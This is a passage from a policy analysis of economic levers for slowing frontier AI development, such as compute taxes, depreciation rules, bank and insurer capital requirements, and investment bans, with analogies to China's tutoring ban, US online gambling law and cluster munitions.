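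The full deduction immediately saves a profitable company $6,300 in federal tax on a $30,000 chip, at the 21% rate. Under the ordinary schedule, the company would save the same amount over six tax years, which is worth about $5,360 today if the company requires a 10% return. The tax break is therefore worth about $940. Without it, the chip would have to earn about 4% more each year to be worth buying.

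The effect on cash would be larger at first. A company that bought $100 billion of chips could deduct only $20 billion in the first year, so it would pay up to $16.8 billion more tax that year and recover the money later. The hyperscalers currently pay low effective rates of federal income tax, which Ramzanali puts at 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon.

In *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior*, Eric Zwick and James Mahon (2017) used data on more than 120,000 US companies to study how companies respond to this tax break. Bonus depreciation is worth more for equipment with a long life, because the company would otherwise wait longer for its deductions. Zwick and Mahon therefore compared industries that buy long-lived equipment with industries that buy short-lived equipment. Bonus depreciation raised investment in eligible equipment by 10.4%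 between 2001 and 2004 and by 16.9% between 2008 and 2010.

That is a large response to a change of a few percent in the cost of equipment. But small companies responded 95% more than large ones, and companies responded strongly only when the deduction gave them cash immediately. Chips are also short-lived, so the deduction is worth less for them than for the equipment that produced that result. The hyperscalers, which are very large, would probably respond less than Zwick and Mahon's averages suggest, unless their recent shortage of free cash has made them more sensitive. OpenAI and Anthropic have little taxable profit to deduct from, so the change would affect them mainly by raising the price of the computing power they rent.

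Wyden would also end two tax breaks for the people who finance new data centres. One is for Opportunity Zone funds, which reduce investors' tax on capital gains in return for investment in poorer areas. The other is for real estate investment trusts, which generally pay no corporate tax on the rent they distribute to shareholders. Ending these tax breaks would affect landlords more than hyperscalers that own their buildings.

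### Why a flat rate misses the danger

The Pigouvian argument for a compute tax is that it could make a developer pay in advance for harm that would fall on other people. In the earlier liability example, where the yearly chance of catastrophe is one in 100, the right tax would be $90 billion a year, the part of the expected harm that the owners could ignore. That is more than Anthropic's yearly revenue, so the tax would amount to a ban. If the chance were one in 10,000, the right tax would be only $900 million a year. Nobody can estimate the chance well enough to choose between these figures.

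Even a government that knew the total harm would have trouble working out how much of it each company caused. The first developer to train a model that can, for example, design a dangerous virus may create a new risk. The tenth may add less, because criminals may already have other ways to get that ability and defenders have had time to prepare.

Suppose ten developers each spend $5 billion on compute for such a model. The leader adds $50 billion of expected harm and the nine followers add $1 billion each, for a total of $59 billion. To raise that amount, a flat tax would have to be 118% of the cost of compute, or $5.9 billion per company. The leader would pay about an eighth of the harm it caused, while each follower would pay almost six times the harm it caused. The tax might persuade some of the followers to stop while the leader went ahead.

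Later developers can be more dangerous than the first if they are careless or publish their models' weights. The first developer may also do the most good. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the US captured about 2% of the total value of their innovations, and the public received most of the rest. If that held for AI and the dangers were small, a Pigouvian would subsidize the first developer.

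One solution is a tax rate that rises steeply with the size of the training run, because the first model with a new ability has usually needed an exceptionally large run. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the government could exempt the first 10^26 operations, tax spending on those between 10^26 and 10^27 at 50%, and tax spending on any beyond that at 300%. A run of 10^27 operations would cost $1 billion plus $450 million in tax. A run five times as large would cost $5 billion plus $12.45 billion in tax. A developer with a total budget of $5 billion could train a model with about 1.9 × 10^27 operations, compared with 5 × 10^27 if there were no tax.

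A company could reduce the tax to $2.25 billion by splitting the large run into five stages and having a different subsidiary train each stage on top of the last. To prevent this, the law would have to count all the computing power that went into a model, whoever supplied it. The EU's AI Act takes this approach to identifying models that pose systemic risk, counting the computing power used for pre-training, later fine-tuning and generating artificial training data.

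Other ways to avoid the tax are harder to prevent. A developer can train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, or stop training earlier and let the finished model work longer on each question, which counts as use rather than training. Much research also takes place in small experiments. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of OpenAI's computing costs in 2024 went to research, and that only a small part of this research spending went to the final training runs of released models. Taxing each company's yearly total of research compute would cover the experiments, but auditors would then have to work out how much of a shared pool of chips was used for research and how much for serving customers.

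Better algorithms also make any fixed threshold outdated. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, matching a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today will take about 10^26 in two years. The Sanders bill requires the Treasury to adjust its threshold every year. Faivre and Cen still call size thresholds "brittle", because companies will redesign their work to stay just below them.

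Japan sets fuel-economy standards by weight class, with weaker standards for heavier cars. Koichiro Ito and James Sallee (2018) found that manufacturers had made about 10% of vehicles heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms, to qualify for weaker standards. A tax on computing power that rises smoothly would give AI developers less reason to stay just below a threshold than one that rises in a few large steps. It would also suit the uncertainty about how much computing power makes training dangerous.

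If the danger does begin suddenly, however, a tax may be the wrong tool. Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that when a regulator doesn't know companies' costs, a limit on quantity works better than a tax if harm rises steeply with quantity. A tax doesn't limit how large a training run the richest company can buy. This is an economic argument for the cap on single training runs that felipecalerof recommends alongside a tax.

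### How long a tax would delay a new capability

A developer with a fixed budget can buy less computing power after a tax, but it can wait until chips and algorithms improve enough to make up the difference. Let g be the yearly gain in what a given sum buys. If g is 3, a dollar buys three times as much useful training next year as it does now. A tax at rate t reduces the compute that the budget buys by a factor of 1 + t, so the developer needs the number of years D for which:

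g^D = 1 + t, or D = ln(1 + t) / ln(g)

With a 50% tax, the delay is 0.405/1.099 = 0.37 years, or about 4.4 months, if g is 3, and about 2.7 months if g is 6. The table applies the formula to the proposals, assuming that developers bear the full cost and that the rate of Wyden's tax is 3%.

| Measure | Rise in the cost of compute | Delay if g = 3 | Delay if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salinas's electricity tax | 1.2% | 4 days | 2 days |
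| Wyden's tax on receipts, at 3% | 3% | 10 days | 6 days |
| End of bonus depreciation | 4% | 13 days | 8 days |
| Compute tax of 50% | 50% | 4.4 months | 2.7 months |
| Sanders's rule, if new shares pay for all compute | 100% | 7.6 months | 4.6 months |
| Compute tax of 300% | 300% | 15.1 months | 9.3 months |

These values of g are plausible. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of 2.8 times a year. The cost of doing the same work on chips has also fallen by perhaps 30% to 40% a year. Together, these gains give a g of about 4, at which a 50% tax would cause a delay of 3.5 months. The paper's range for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, implies a range of g that includes both values in the table.

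The tax delays progress once and does not slow it after that. With a 50% tax and g = 3, a model due in January 2028 would arrive in mid-May 2028, and one due in January 2030 would arrive in mid-May 2030. To keep slowing progress, the government would have to keep raising the rate. To cut the yearly gain from 4 to 2, the tax would have to double the total price of compute every year, which requires a rate of 100% in the first year, 300% in the second and 700% in the third. If the government repealed the tax, developers could spend their full budgets on compute again and would soon make up the lost time.

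A delay of a few months might still be valuable if it came at the right moment, such as felipecalerof's critical window. A tax on using compute could take effect quickly. A tax on buying chips would act more slowly, because developers could keep training on the chips they already had and would stock up if the tax were announced in advance.

The formula's weakest assumption is that budgets stay fixed. A developer whose budget is growing catches up sooner. With g = 3 and a budget that grows by 84% a year, as the hyperscalers' capital spending recently did, the delay from a 50% tax falls from 4.4 to 2.8 months. A developer in a close race might also raise its budget to cover the tax, in which case there would be no delay. A developer whose investors were already nervous might cut its budget instead.

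*Do R&D Tax Credits Work?* (Nicholas Bloom, Rachel Griffith and John Van Reenen, 2002) gives a rough idea of how companies respond to changes in the cost of research. In nine rich countries from 1979 to 1997, a 10% fall in that cost raised the amount of research by just over 1% in the short run and just under 10% in the long run. The long-run figure is close to what a fixed budget implies. But if AI developers responded as little as these companies did in the short run, a 50% tax would at first delay them by about two weeks. The comparison is rough because a 50% tax is much larger than most of the changes in the study.

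Chipmakers could offset part of the delay by cutting their prices. Nvidia keeps about three-quarters of its revenue after production costs, so a $30,000 chip costs it perhaps $7,500 to make. If a 50% tax threatened its sales, Nvidia could lower the price to $20,000, and the buyer would again pay $30,000 including the tax. The government would take $10,000 per chip from Nvidia's profit, and developers would train as much as before. Nvidia would have little reason to cut prices that far while customers are waiting for chips, but even if a tax shortened the queue, factories would probably still sell every chip they could make. Nvidia could also sell more chips abroad.

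The formula could underestimate the delay, because researchers also use compute to test new algorithms. Less compute may therefore mean slower algorithmic improvement as well as smaller models. If the tax reduced g from 4 to 3.8, the delay would grow by about half a month for every year the tax remained in force. Developers might counter this by hiring more researchers, since the tax doesn't apply to salaries.

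### Raising money and slowing development

Gordon and Patel, of the Tax Policy Center, point out that better algorithms would shrink the base of a compute tax over time. They also see a conflict between revenue and deterrence, but how severe it would be depends on how easily companies can avoid the tax. If developers keep to a compute budget of $100 billion a year, a 50% tax raises $33 billion and also slows them, by reducing the compute they buy by a third. If they can move or relabel most of their work, the same tax may neither raise money nor slow them.

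Economists who care mainly about revenue would leave training untaxed. *Future tax policy*, by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, distinguishes final AI services, such as a chatbot that someone uses at home, from productive investment. Korinek is an unpaid adviser to Anthropic, which had no part in the analysis. Taxing only the final services would fit the rule Albrecht cites against taxing what businesses buy to make other things. A government that wants to slow frontier development has to tax the investment itself, so it can't rely on a tax designed for revenue.

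A tax on windfall profits, meaning profits above a normal return, would discourage training least, because a developer that expects to keep part of an unusually large profit still has a reason to pursue it. Faivre and Cen suggest such a tax to address the risks of very large models, since the government would not need to define a large training run. They concede that it wouldn't distinguish dangerous work from useful work. It would also raise little from Anthropic until the company earned steady profits.

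According to Faivre and Cen, a tax can change behaviour if officials can measure the taxed activity, if that activity closely tracks the harm, and if companies can reduce it. A tax on use suits harms that grow with use, such as the strain on a local electricity grid. A tax on development suits harms that begin when a company creates a model, especially irreversible ones. Electricity use is easy to measure because utilities already meter it, but it is a poor guide to catastrophic risk because a kilowatt-hour would be taxed the same whether it powered a dangerous experiment or a weather forecast.

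Faivre and Cen also warn that companies may treat a tax as a fee that entitles them to carry on, and may lobby for exemptions that leave smaller competitors paying. A lower rate for models that pass safety tests would give developers a reason to improve safety, but developers might train their models to pass the tests without making them safer. Faivre and Cen therefore want taxes to supplement direct regulation and help pay for it.

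A very small tax could fund federal testing of advanced models. Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which does this testing, up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Anthropic spent an estimated $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. A 0.1% tax on that spending would have raised almost $9 million in six months and, by the formula, delayed the company's next model by less than a day.

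## Whether rules for banks, insurers and funds would cut off lending

Rules for lenders affect only what a company buys with borrowed money, whereas a compute tax applies however the company pays for its chips. But governments could introduce the lending rules quickly through existing supervisors.

### How a risk weight changes the price of a loan

A bank funds most of its lending with deposits and other borrowing, and the rest with capital, which is mainly its shareholders' money. When borrowers default, the shareholders lose first, so depositors are safer if the bank has more capital. The Basel rules, a set of international standards that governments write into their own law, calculate the minimum like this:

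required capital = loan × risk weight × capital ratio

Riskier kinds of loan have higher risk weights. On a $100 million loan with a risk weight of 100% and a capital ratio of 8%, the bank needs $8 million of capital. If supervisors raise the risk weight to 150%, the bank needs $12 million, so it must replace $4 million of deposits with capital. If capital costs ten percentage points more than deposits, this adds $400,000 to the bank's annual funding costs, and the loan must earn about 0.4 percentage points more to cover it.

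The table extends the example to higher weights. The last column is for a company that pays for its chips entirely with bank loans and has no other lender. It uses the same $30,000 chip and elasticities as before.

| Risk weight | Required capital | Extra interest (percentage points) | Fall in chips owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $8 million | 0 | 0 |
| 150% | $12 million | 0.4 | 0.3–1.1% |
| 250% | $20 million | 1.2 | 0.9–3.4% |
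| 1,250% | $100 million | 9.2 | 7–26% |

At a risk weight of 1,250%, a bank can't use any deposits to fund the loan. Finance Watch, a Brussels campaign group, has proposed that weight for loans that finance new fossil-fuel reserves. The Basel rules already give unrated project loans a weight of 130% during construction and 100% once the project is running, so a 150% weight for data centres would be a fairly small change.

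Banks may also respond by lending less instead of charging more. *The Real Effects of Bank Capital Requirements* (Henri Fraisse, Mathias Lé and David Thesmar, 2020) used French loan records and found that a bank lent a company 2.3% to 4.5% less when the capital requirement on that loan rose by one percentage point. At that rate, a rise from 8% to 12% would reduce bank lending by roughly 9% to 18%, though borrowers could replace some of it elsewhere.

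An extra 0.4 percentage points of interest would matter little to most AI borrowers. Anthropic's revenue grew 1,368% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Cyprus Mail, and a company growing that fast would not cancel a data centre because its loan cost 7.4% instead of 7%.

Lenders have already raised their prices by more than that. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI bubble fears push lenders that bankrolled boom to pull back* reports that funding costs for data-centre asset-backed securities (bonds repaid from rents) rose by more than one percentage point in 2026. The extra interest hyperscalers pay on ten-year bonds, compared with government bonds, rose by about 0.5 points. The hyperscalers still sold $296 billion of bonds, according to Goldman Sachs, more than the bank had forecast for the whole year.

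Smaller borrowers seem more sensitive. US sales of bonds backed by data centres fell 19.9% in the three months to early November compared with a year earlier. Some of that fall may have happened because lenders refused to lend at all, a possibility not included in the loan example.

### What supervisors have said and done

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) describes how quickly AI companies have turned to debt. The hyperscalers owed 3% of outstanding US investment-grade debt (bonds with a low risk of default) at the end of 2025, but sold over 15% of new issues in the first months of 2026. AI companies also accounted for 41% of new US high-yield bonds, excluding those that replaced old debt.

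The Bank is worried partly because lenders often expect repayment over more than ten years, while a data centre may become outdated sooner. It modelled a collapse in confidence in which US shares fell 45% and the UK economy shrank by 2.2%. UK banks had already withstood harsher conditions in its stress tests, so the scenario gave it little reason to tighten their capital rules.

According to the Greek news site Reporter.gr, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey said in July that the Bank was not considering new measures against the risks from high AI valuations. He said it first needed to better understand the effects on financial stability. In its next report, in November, the Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). Deputy Governor Katharine Braddick said resilience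 to a loss of confidence in AI was "a very live part of our supervision".

On the same day, the Bank announced plans to lower capital requirements. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) puts the reduction at 0.3 percentage points, enough to free about £100 billion for lending. The Bank had already lowered the requirements in December 2025, for the first time since the 2008 financial crisis (Insurance Journal, 2025).

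US regulators gave similar warnings on November 13. The Federal Reserve said the largest US banks had nearly $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers and the funds and utilities that support them, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, warned lenders about opaque funding, hardware that loses value quickly and local opposition to data centres, according to Hill's *OCC Flags Credit Risks For Banks In AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026).

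The European Central Bank has asked some banks for details of their data-centre loans, and at least one bank took the request as a call for caution, according to The Business Times' *ECB steps up scrutiny of European banks’ AI industry exposure*. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund listed a reassessment of AI's prospects among the main risks to world growth. The same month, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, reported in *Financing the AI boom* that private credit loans to AI companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion.

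None of these warnings came with a higher risk weight or a cap on lending to AI companies. Supervisors want banks to survive if AI disappoints investors, but have not said they want AI to develop more slowly. The Bank of England wants to remove obstacles to long-term investment in data centres because it expects them to support economic growth. A supervisor with these aims would have little reason to stop a bank from lending to a company that trains dangerous models if the loan is likely to be repaid.

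Some banks have limited their own lending to data centres. Crédit Agricole reached its internal cap for the sector and tried to sell about $19 million of a loan in Hong Kong, according to The Business Times' *Hong Kong data centre loan sale shows banks limiting sector exposure*. JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG spent months trying to share a $38 billion loan package for Oracle-linked data centres with other lenders, according to The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks*. Banks have examined these loans more closely since the Democrats won Congress because they fear new rules, but the sales began months earlier, according to Omni's *Oro för AI-utbyggnaden*, a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report.

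### When lending moves to funds

In 2013, US regulators discouraged banks from making leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already have heavy debts. They warned in guidance that debt above six times a company's yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation would raise concerns in most industries.

*Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared the largest, most closely supervised banks with smaller banks and non-bank lenders. The large banks cut their leveraged lending mainly after regulators clarified the guidance in late 2014. Much of the business moved to non-bank lenders, which then borrowed more from banks, possibly to fund the loans the banks had stopped making.

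The guidance therefore changed who made the loans more than it reduced the banks' exposure to them. Two of the three agencies that issued it, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, withdrew from it in December 2025, partly because it had pushed lending outside the banks.

Capital rules can encourage the same arrangement. Sergey Chernenko, Robert Ialenti and David Scharfstein argue in *Bank Capital and the Growth of Private Credit* that a bank often needs much less capital to lend to a credit fund than to lend to the fund's borrowers directly. Suppose a fund buys $100 million of data-centre loans, using $40 million from its investors and $60 million from a bank. If the bank's loan to the fund has a risk weight of 20%, the bank needs $960,000 of capital. If it made the data-centre loans itself, at a 150% risk weight, it would need $12 million.

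Regulators could close this route by giving the bank's loan to the fund the same weight as the loans the fund makes. They would have to trace the money through several companies, and the Bank of England says financial firms may not know their own full exposure to AI.

Other lenders do not always replace all the lending that banks withdraw. Shekhar Aiyar, Charles Calomiris and Tomasz Wieladek studied UK banks between 1998 and 2007, when the regulator set a different capital requirement for each bank. Banks lent less when their requirements rose. Branches of foreign banks, which the requirements did not cover, replaced only about a third of the lost lending. But the private credit market was much smaller then, and those branches had no special reason to seek out borrowers who had lost loans.

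### Insurers as lenders and guarantors

Insurers buy bonds backed by data centres and take on some of the risk of bank loans. Barclays has bought credit insurance on its AI loans, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. In a typical deal, insurers cover 20% to 50% of a loan and receive 50% to 70% of what the bank expects to earn on the insured part.

This insurance can undo the effect of a higher risk weight. If insurers cover half of the $100 million loan, and regulators let the bank apply the insurer's 50% risk weight to that half, the bank needs $6 million of capital for the uninsured half and $2 million for the insured half, which brings the total back to $8 million. If the bank earns a margin of two percentage points, the insurance costs it $500,000 to $700,000 a year. That is more than the $400,000 saved on capital, but the bank also avoids half the loss if the borrower defaults.

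A rule to limit AI lending would therefore have to cover insurers too. Regulators already require insurers to hold more capital against riskier investments, and insurers respond to such rules. Bo Becker, Marcus Opp and Farzad Saidi studied a 2009 US reform that largely removed the requirement for insurers to hold capital against unexpected losses on mortgage bonds. Insurers became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage bonds than other downgraded bonds, and they bought a larger share of new risky mortgage bonds. A higher capital requirement for data-centre bonds would probably make insurers buy fewer of them. It would also affect Apollo, which owns the life insurer Athene and places many of its loans there.

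Rules for funds mostly limit how much a fund may borrow. EU rules for funds that make loans, which took effect in April 2026, limit the investments of a closed-ended fund (one whose investors can't withdraw early) to three times its investors' money. A fund at that limit can still put most of its money into AI by lending less to other companies. To reduce only AI lending, a government would have to cap the share of its money that each fund could lend to AI companies.

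### Banks that stopped lending to coal companies

Many banks have adopted policies against financing coal since the mid-2010s. In *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, Daniel Green and Boris Vallee scored the strictness of these policies and compared coal companies whose usual lenders had strict policies with those whose usual lenders did not. Both groups faced competition from cheap gas and renewable energy, so the comparison helps separate the effect of the banks' withdrawal from the effect of the industry's decline.

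Companies that faced strict policies borrowed about a quarter less than the others. Their total debt also fell, so they didn't fully replace bank loans with borrowing from bondholders or funds. They were also more likely to close coal-fired power plants. This is much stronger evidence of an effect on production than the studies of shareholders who sold their stock.

*Carbon Emissions and the Bank-Lending Channel*, by Marcin Kacperczyk and José-Luis Peydró, covers high-emission companies in many industries. Companies that had borrowed from banks with climate commitments later received less credit, and reduced their debt and investment. The loss of credit made them smaller, but they did little to reduce their emissions.

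But banks' promises do not always reduce lending. *Business as Usual* (2024), by Parinitha Sastry, Emil Verner and David Marques-Ibanez, used lending records from 19 European countries and found that banks with net-zero commitments did not cut lending to polluting companies more than other banks did. Coal policies often state which projects a bank will refuse, while a net-zero commitment lets a bank keep its customers and hope that they pollute less. A legal limit on AI lending would need to be at least as specific as the coal policies.

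Coal companies had trouble replacing their banks for several reasons. A new lender has to learn about a company's managers and assets, which its usual bank already knows. Many banks left at about the same time, and some insurers and bond investors were also avoiding coal. The remaining lenders had to consider whether anyone would refinance a company in ten years, when it might be selling even less coal.

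The hyperscalers are in a much better position. Most have low debt and credit ratings of AA− or higher, according to the Bank of England, so they can sell bonds to investors worldwide instead of borrowing from banks. Anthropic can draw on its cash or turn to its suppliers for funding.

Neoclouds and independent data-centre developers are more like coal companies. They have little spare cash, and buyers of bonds backed by rents usually want a finished building with a tenant. Banks can lend in stages during construction, which few bond investors want to do. Strict limits on construction loans could therefore stop some projects, although a hyperscaler might pay for the construction or buy the unfinished site.

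Lenders can respond strongly to a rule about their customers, as some have with data centres in Southeast Asia. After the US tightened its controls on chip exports, banks including Citigroup, DBS and OCBC asked data-centre companies who was using their chips, according to The Standard's *Banks press Southeast Asia data center clients on US chip curbs*. Banks may delay some loans until the borrowers show that they comply. Such checks could support a legal limit on training, because a bank can demand records from a borrower before paying out each part of a loan.

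Even then, many loans have little connection to frontier training. In The Business Times' *US chip restrictions could slow AI financing*, OCBC's chief executive said that less than half a percent of the bank's financing in this area was for AI training. Most of the rest was for hyperscalers, which may use some of the space for their own AI training. But a limit on all data-centre loans would also stop many projects that serve ordinary cloud customers.

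### Capital requirements for AI developers

A separate proposal would apply the idea behind the Basel rules to AI developers themselves. A developer would have to hold more capital if assessors judged its models more dangerous. Supporters hope managers would then make their models safer to free the money for other uses.

Bank capital requirements would not work if governments simply applied them to AI companies. They make a bank get some of its funding from shareholders, but the bank can still lend that money out. This restrains banks because they would otherwise fund nearly everything with deposits and debt. Anthropic has raised most of its money from shareholders, so it would probably meet an ordinary capital requirement without changing anything. To affect Anthropic, the rule would have to make it keep money in safe assets instead of spending it on chips.

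Suppose the required reserve were 5% of yearly revenue for a developer whose models had passed demanding tests, and 30% for one whose models nobody could reliably test. At its current revenue of $68 billion a year, Anthropic would need $20.4 billion at the higher rate, less than a tenth of its cash after the listing. If the reserve earned 4% and investors required a 10% return, holding it would cost Anthropic about $1.2 billion a year. It would save about $1 billion of that if its models passed the tests. OpenAI would need $15 billion at the higher rate, which might force it to postpone some purchases.

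A bank loses money automatically when a borrower defaults, but victims could collect from a developer's reserve only if they won in court. A reserve requirement would therefore work better together with strict liability.

Measuring the danger is the hardest part. Banks can estimate default rates from thousands of past loans, yet their estimates are still unreliable. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which writes the rules, reported on a test in which 32 large banks assessed the same hypothetical loans. Their estimates differed enough that they could move a bank's capital ratio from 10% to as low as 8% or as high as 12%.

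Banks also have a reason to understate their risk. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, used German loan records to show that when regulators let banks calculate risk with their own models, the banks systematically underreported it, and did so more when they had more to gain. An AI developer that assessed its own models would have the same incentive, and outside assessors might depend on the developer for information.

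Rare disasters are even harder to estimate. The Basel rules once let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed against events such as a huge fraud. The capital had to cover losses in all but the worst year in a thousand. The Basel Committee decided in 2017 to abolish this method because the models were too complex and banks' results were hard to compare. The replacement formula uses the size of a bank's business and, in many countries, its past losses. Applied to AI, it would require no more capital from a careless developer than from a careful one of the same size until the careless one had an accident.

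Regulators could instead base fixed risk weights on things they can check, such as the computing power used in training, the security of the model weights and whether the developer has published them. Companies would find fixed risk weights harder to manipulate than a risk estimate. But the first Basel rules, agreed in 1988, gave almost every business loan a risk weight of 100%, so a bank could earn more interest by lending to a riskier company without holding more capital. Fixed risk weights for AI would similarly give developers no reason to reduce dangers the regulator had left out.

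## Whether outright bans on investment work

Higher capital requirements still let banks lend to AI companies, but at a higher price, whereas a ban makes investing in them illegal. Governments have banned investment in private tutoring, cluster munitions and Chinese AI, and the US has banned payments to online gambling companies.

### Private tutoring in China

China's Double Reduction policy on private tutoring took effect on July 24, 2021 (General Office of the CPC Central Committee and General Office of the State Council, *Opinions on Further Easing the Burden of Homework and Off-campus Training*, 2021). It barred companies that teach school subjects to children in grades 1 to 9 from listing on a stock market. Listed companies could no longer buy these businesses, whether with shares or cash. Foreigners could not own stakes in them, even through variable interest entities, which are contracts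 that give foreigners the profits of a Chinese company they can't legally own.

The same document required existing tutoring centres to become non-profit organisations, barred local authorities from licensing new ones, and prohibited centres from teaching school subjects at weekends or in the holidays. Local governments enforced the rules through inspections, undercover visits and published blacklists, as Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy*.

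Shares in the leading tutoring companies fell about 60% on the day of the announcement. By March 2022 all 25 listed companies had stopped teaching school subjects to primary and middle school pupils, according to Asia News Network (2022). Revenue at one of them, TAL Education, fell 76.8% in the next financial year.

Most tutoring centres closed too. The education ministry counted about 124,000 before the rules and 9,728 at the end of February 2022, a fall of 92%, as Feng reports in *China tech crackdown*. Tutoring companies' job advertisements fell 89% within four months, according to Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025). *The Economic Toll of China’s Tutoring Ban*, a summary of their research, roughly estimates the loss at more than three million job openings. Arts and sports centres also shrank despite the government's encouragement, partly because the same entrepreneurs often owned both kinds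 of business.

The official count may exaggerate the closures. Liu and colleagues counted tutoring centres on a popular Chinese map app and found little reduction in their number. This may be because many centres switched to other subjects, or because the app kept listing centres that had closed.

Tutoring fell by less than the number of centres. Average household spending on it dropped 39%, from 2,454 yuan in 2021 to 1,508 yuan in 2022, according to an education institute's report summarised in Caixin Global's *From cram schools to smart tablets AI fuels China's new edtech boom* (2026). Tutoring's share of families' education budgets recovered slightly in 2023. Families also bought learning tablets and hired individual tutors, whom inspectors cannot easily find.

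Researchers disagree about how much of the tutoring moved underground. Pang, Xue and Xiao (2025), in *The Impact of the “Double Reduction” Policy on the Participation and Expenditure*, found that fewer children received academic tutoring and families spent less on it in cities that piloted the policy than in other cities. But Liu and colleagues, who surveyed about 10,000 mothers, found that households in cities with stricter enforcement spent 18% to 62% more on tutoring of all kinds than households in the least strict cities, and more of their children had individual tutors. The poorest quarter of households did not spend more, and their children's class rankings fell.

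Both comparisons have weaknesses. The mothers had to remember in late 2023 what they had spent since 2019, and officials may have been strictest where parents kept hiring tutors. The pilot cities did not clearly close more centres than other cities. Beijing closed just over 80% of its centres, while Changchun, which was not a pilot city, closed all of them. The national spending figures fit Pang and colleagues' result better. Probably fewer children had tutors, but those who did paid more.

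Five years later, the government is still trying to enforce the policy. It again ordered strict control of academic tutoring in December 2026, according to VietNamNet's *Dạy thêm trái phép gia tăng sau 5 năm*, a Vietnamese account of a South China Morning Post report. A mother in Shanghai said parents find tutors through brokers who wait outside school gates.

### How much the finance ban added

China banned outside investment and profit on the same day, so the fall in share prices does not show how much each ban contributed. But the profit ban alone would have made the shares almost worthless, even if investors could still legally buy them, because a non-profit school cannot pay dividends.

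Most of the 124,000 centres were probably small businesses that relied on parents' fees and had never sold shares or taken foreign money. The ban on outside investment cannot explain why they closed. The limits on fees may have affected them more, because centres had used prepayments to cover their costs and could now charge for no more than three months in advance.

The policy left most tutoring for senior high school pupils alone. According to Liu and colleagues, more than 6,000 centres still offered it in March 2025, over 2,000 of them for profit. These centres also faced fewer limits on their hours, so it is unclear how much of their survival was due to being allowed to make a profit. Still, a ban on outside investment alone would probably have hurt mainly the large chains, which had used investors' money to advertise and cut prices.

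Some of the chains survived. TAL moved into enrichment classes and learning tablets, and its revenue in the year to February 2025 was about $2.3 billion, half what it was before the rules. An AI developer that could no longer train new models might likewise keep earning money from its existing ones.

### Online gambling in the US

The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 targeted payments to gambling companies but did not ban investment in them. The act made it a crime for a gambling business to knowingly accept card payments, transfers or cheques for bets that other federal or state laws already prohibited. The Justice Department could prosecute the companies, while the Treasury and the Federal Reserve wrote rules requiring banks to block the payments. Banks did not have to comply until June 2010.

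The effect on investors was immediate. PartyGaming, the owner of PartyPoker, had listed in London in 2005 at a value of $8.46 billion. It stopped accepting US players before President Bush signed the act, and the other listed companies followed. According to Gambling and the Law's *PartyPoker bets $105 million on return to U.S.*, online gambling shares lost $8 billion in one day.

Many private companies stayed. Soon after the act passed, the law professor Rose (2006) wrote in *The Real-World Impact Of The New Internet Gambling Act* that privately owned operators were quietly delighted. They could take over their listed rivals' customers, and they did not need to sell shares because players' fees covered their costs. By April 2011, PokerStars and Full Tilt, both private, together held just under 80% of the online poker market, according to Ifrah Law (2012).

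Poker companies found ways around the payment rules. Prosecutors alleged that they disguised players' deposits as purchases of goods such as jewellery and golf balls. A small bank in Utah allegedly agreed to handle the money in return for a $10 million investment. According to Batt (2021), offshore gambling continued largely uninterrupted until the government prosecuted the companies' founders.

On April 15, 2011, the Justice Department charged the founders of the three largest poker sites, seized the sites' US web addresses and sought about $3 billion. All three sites cut off US players, as Card Player reports. Smaller foreign sites kept accepting Americans, and in 2013 Nevada, Delaware and New Jersey began licensing online gambling. The prosecutions broke up the largest businesses, which the payment ban had failed to do in more than four years, but neither the prosecutions nor the ban ended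 online gambling.

The AI companies that can pay for research from their own profits, such as Alphabet and Microsoft, are listed and have most of their assets in the US. They would probably obey a ban, as PartyGaming did. However, a rule that covered only listed companies would give an advantage to OpenAI, which is still private.

### Cluster munitions

Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and some that fail to explode on landing kill civilians later. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans them and also bans helping anyone make them. At least 11 countries, including Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Italy, have also explicitly banned investment in the producers. Belgium passed the first such law in 2007.

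Financial regulators enforce these laws, but the laws have gaps. The Dutch ban, in force since 2013, exempts funds that track an index in which the producers make up less than 5%. A producer worth billions of dollars could fall under that limit in a broad index.

Some of the best-known investors divested before any law required them to. Large Dutch pension funds sold their holdings after a television documentary in 2007. Norway's state oil fund excluded Textron, a US maker of aircraft and weapons, around the start of 2009 under its own ethical guidelines. But US, Chinese and South Korean institutions could still invest, because their countries had not joined the convention. The Dutch peace group PAX found 166 financial institutions with $31 billion invested in six producers in 2017.

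A year later PAX found only 88 institutions with $9 billion invested in seven producers. Most of the fall seems to have come from changes in the list of producers rather than from investors selling. Textron and Orbital ATK, two US companies with many large shareholders, were no longer on the list because they had stopped making the weapon.

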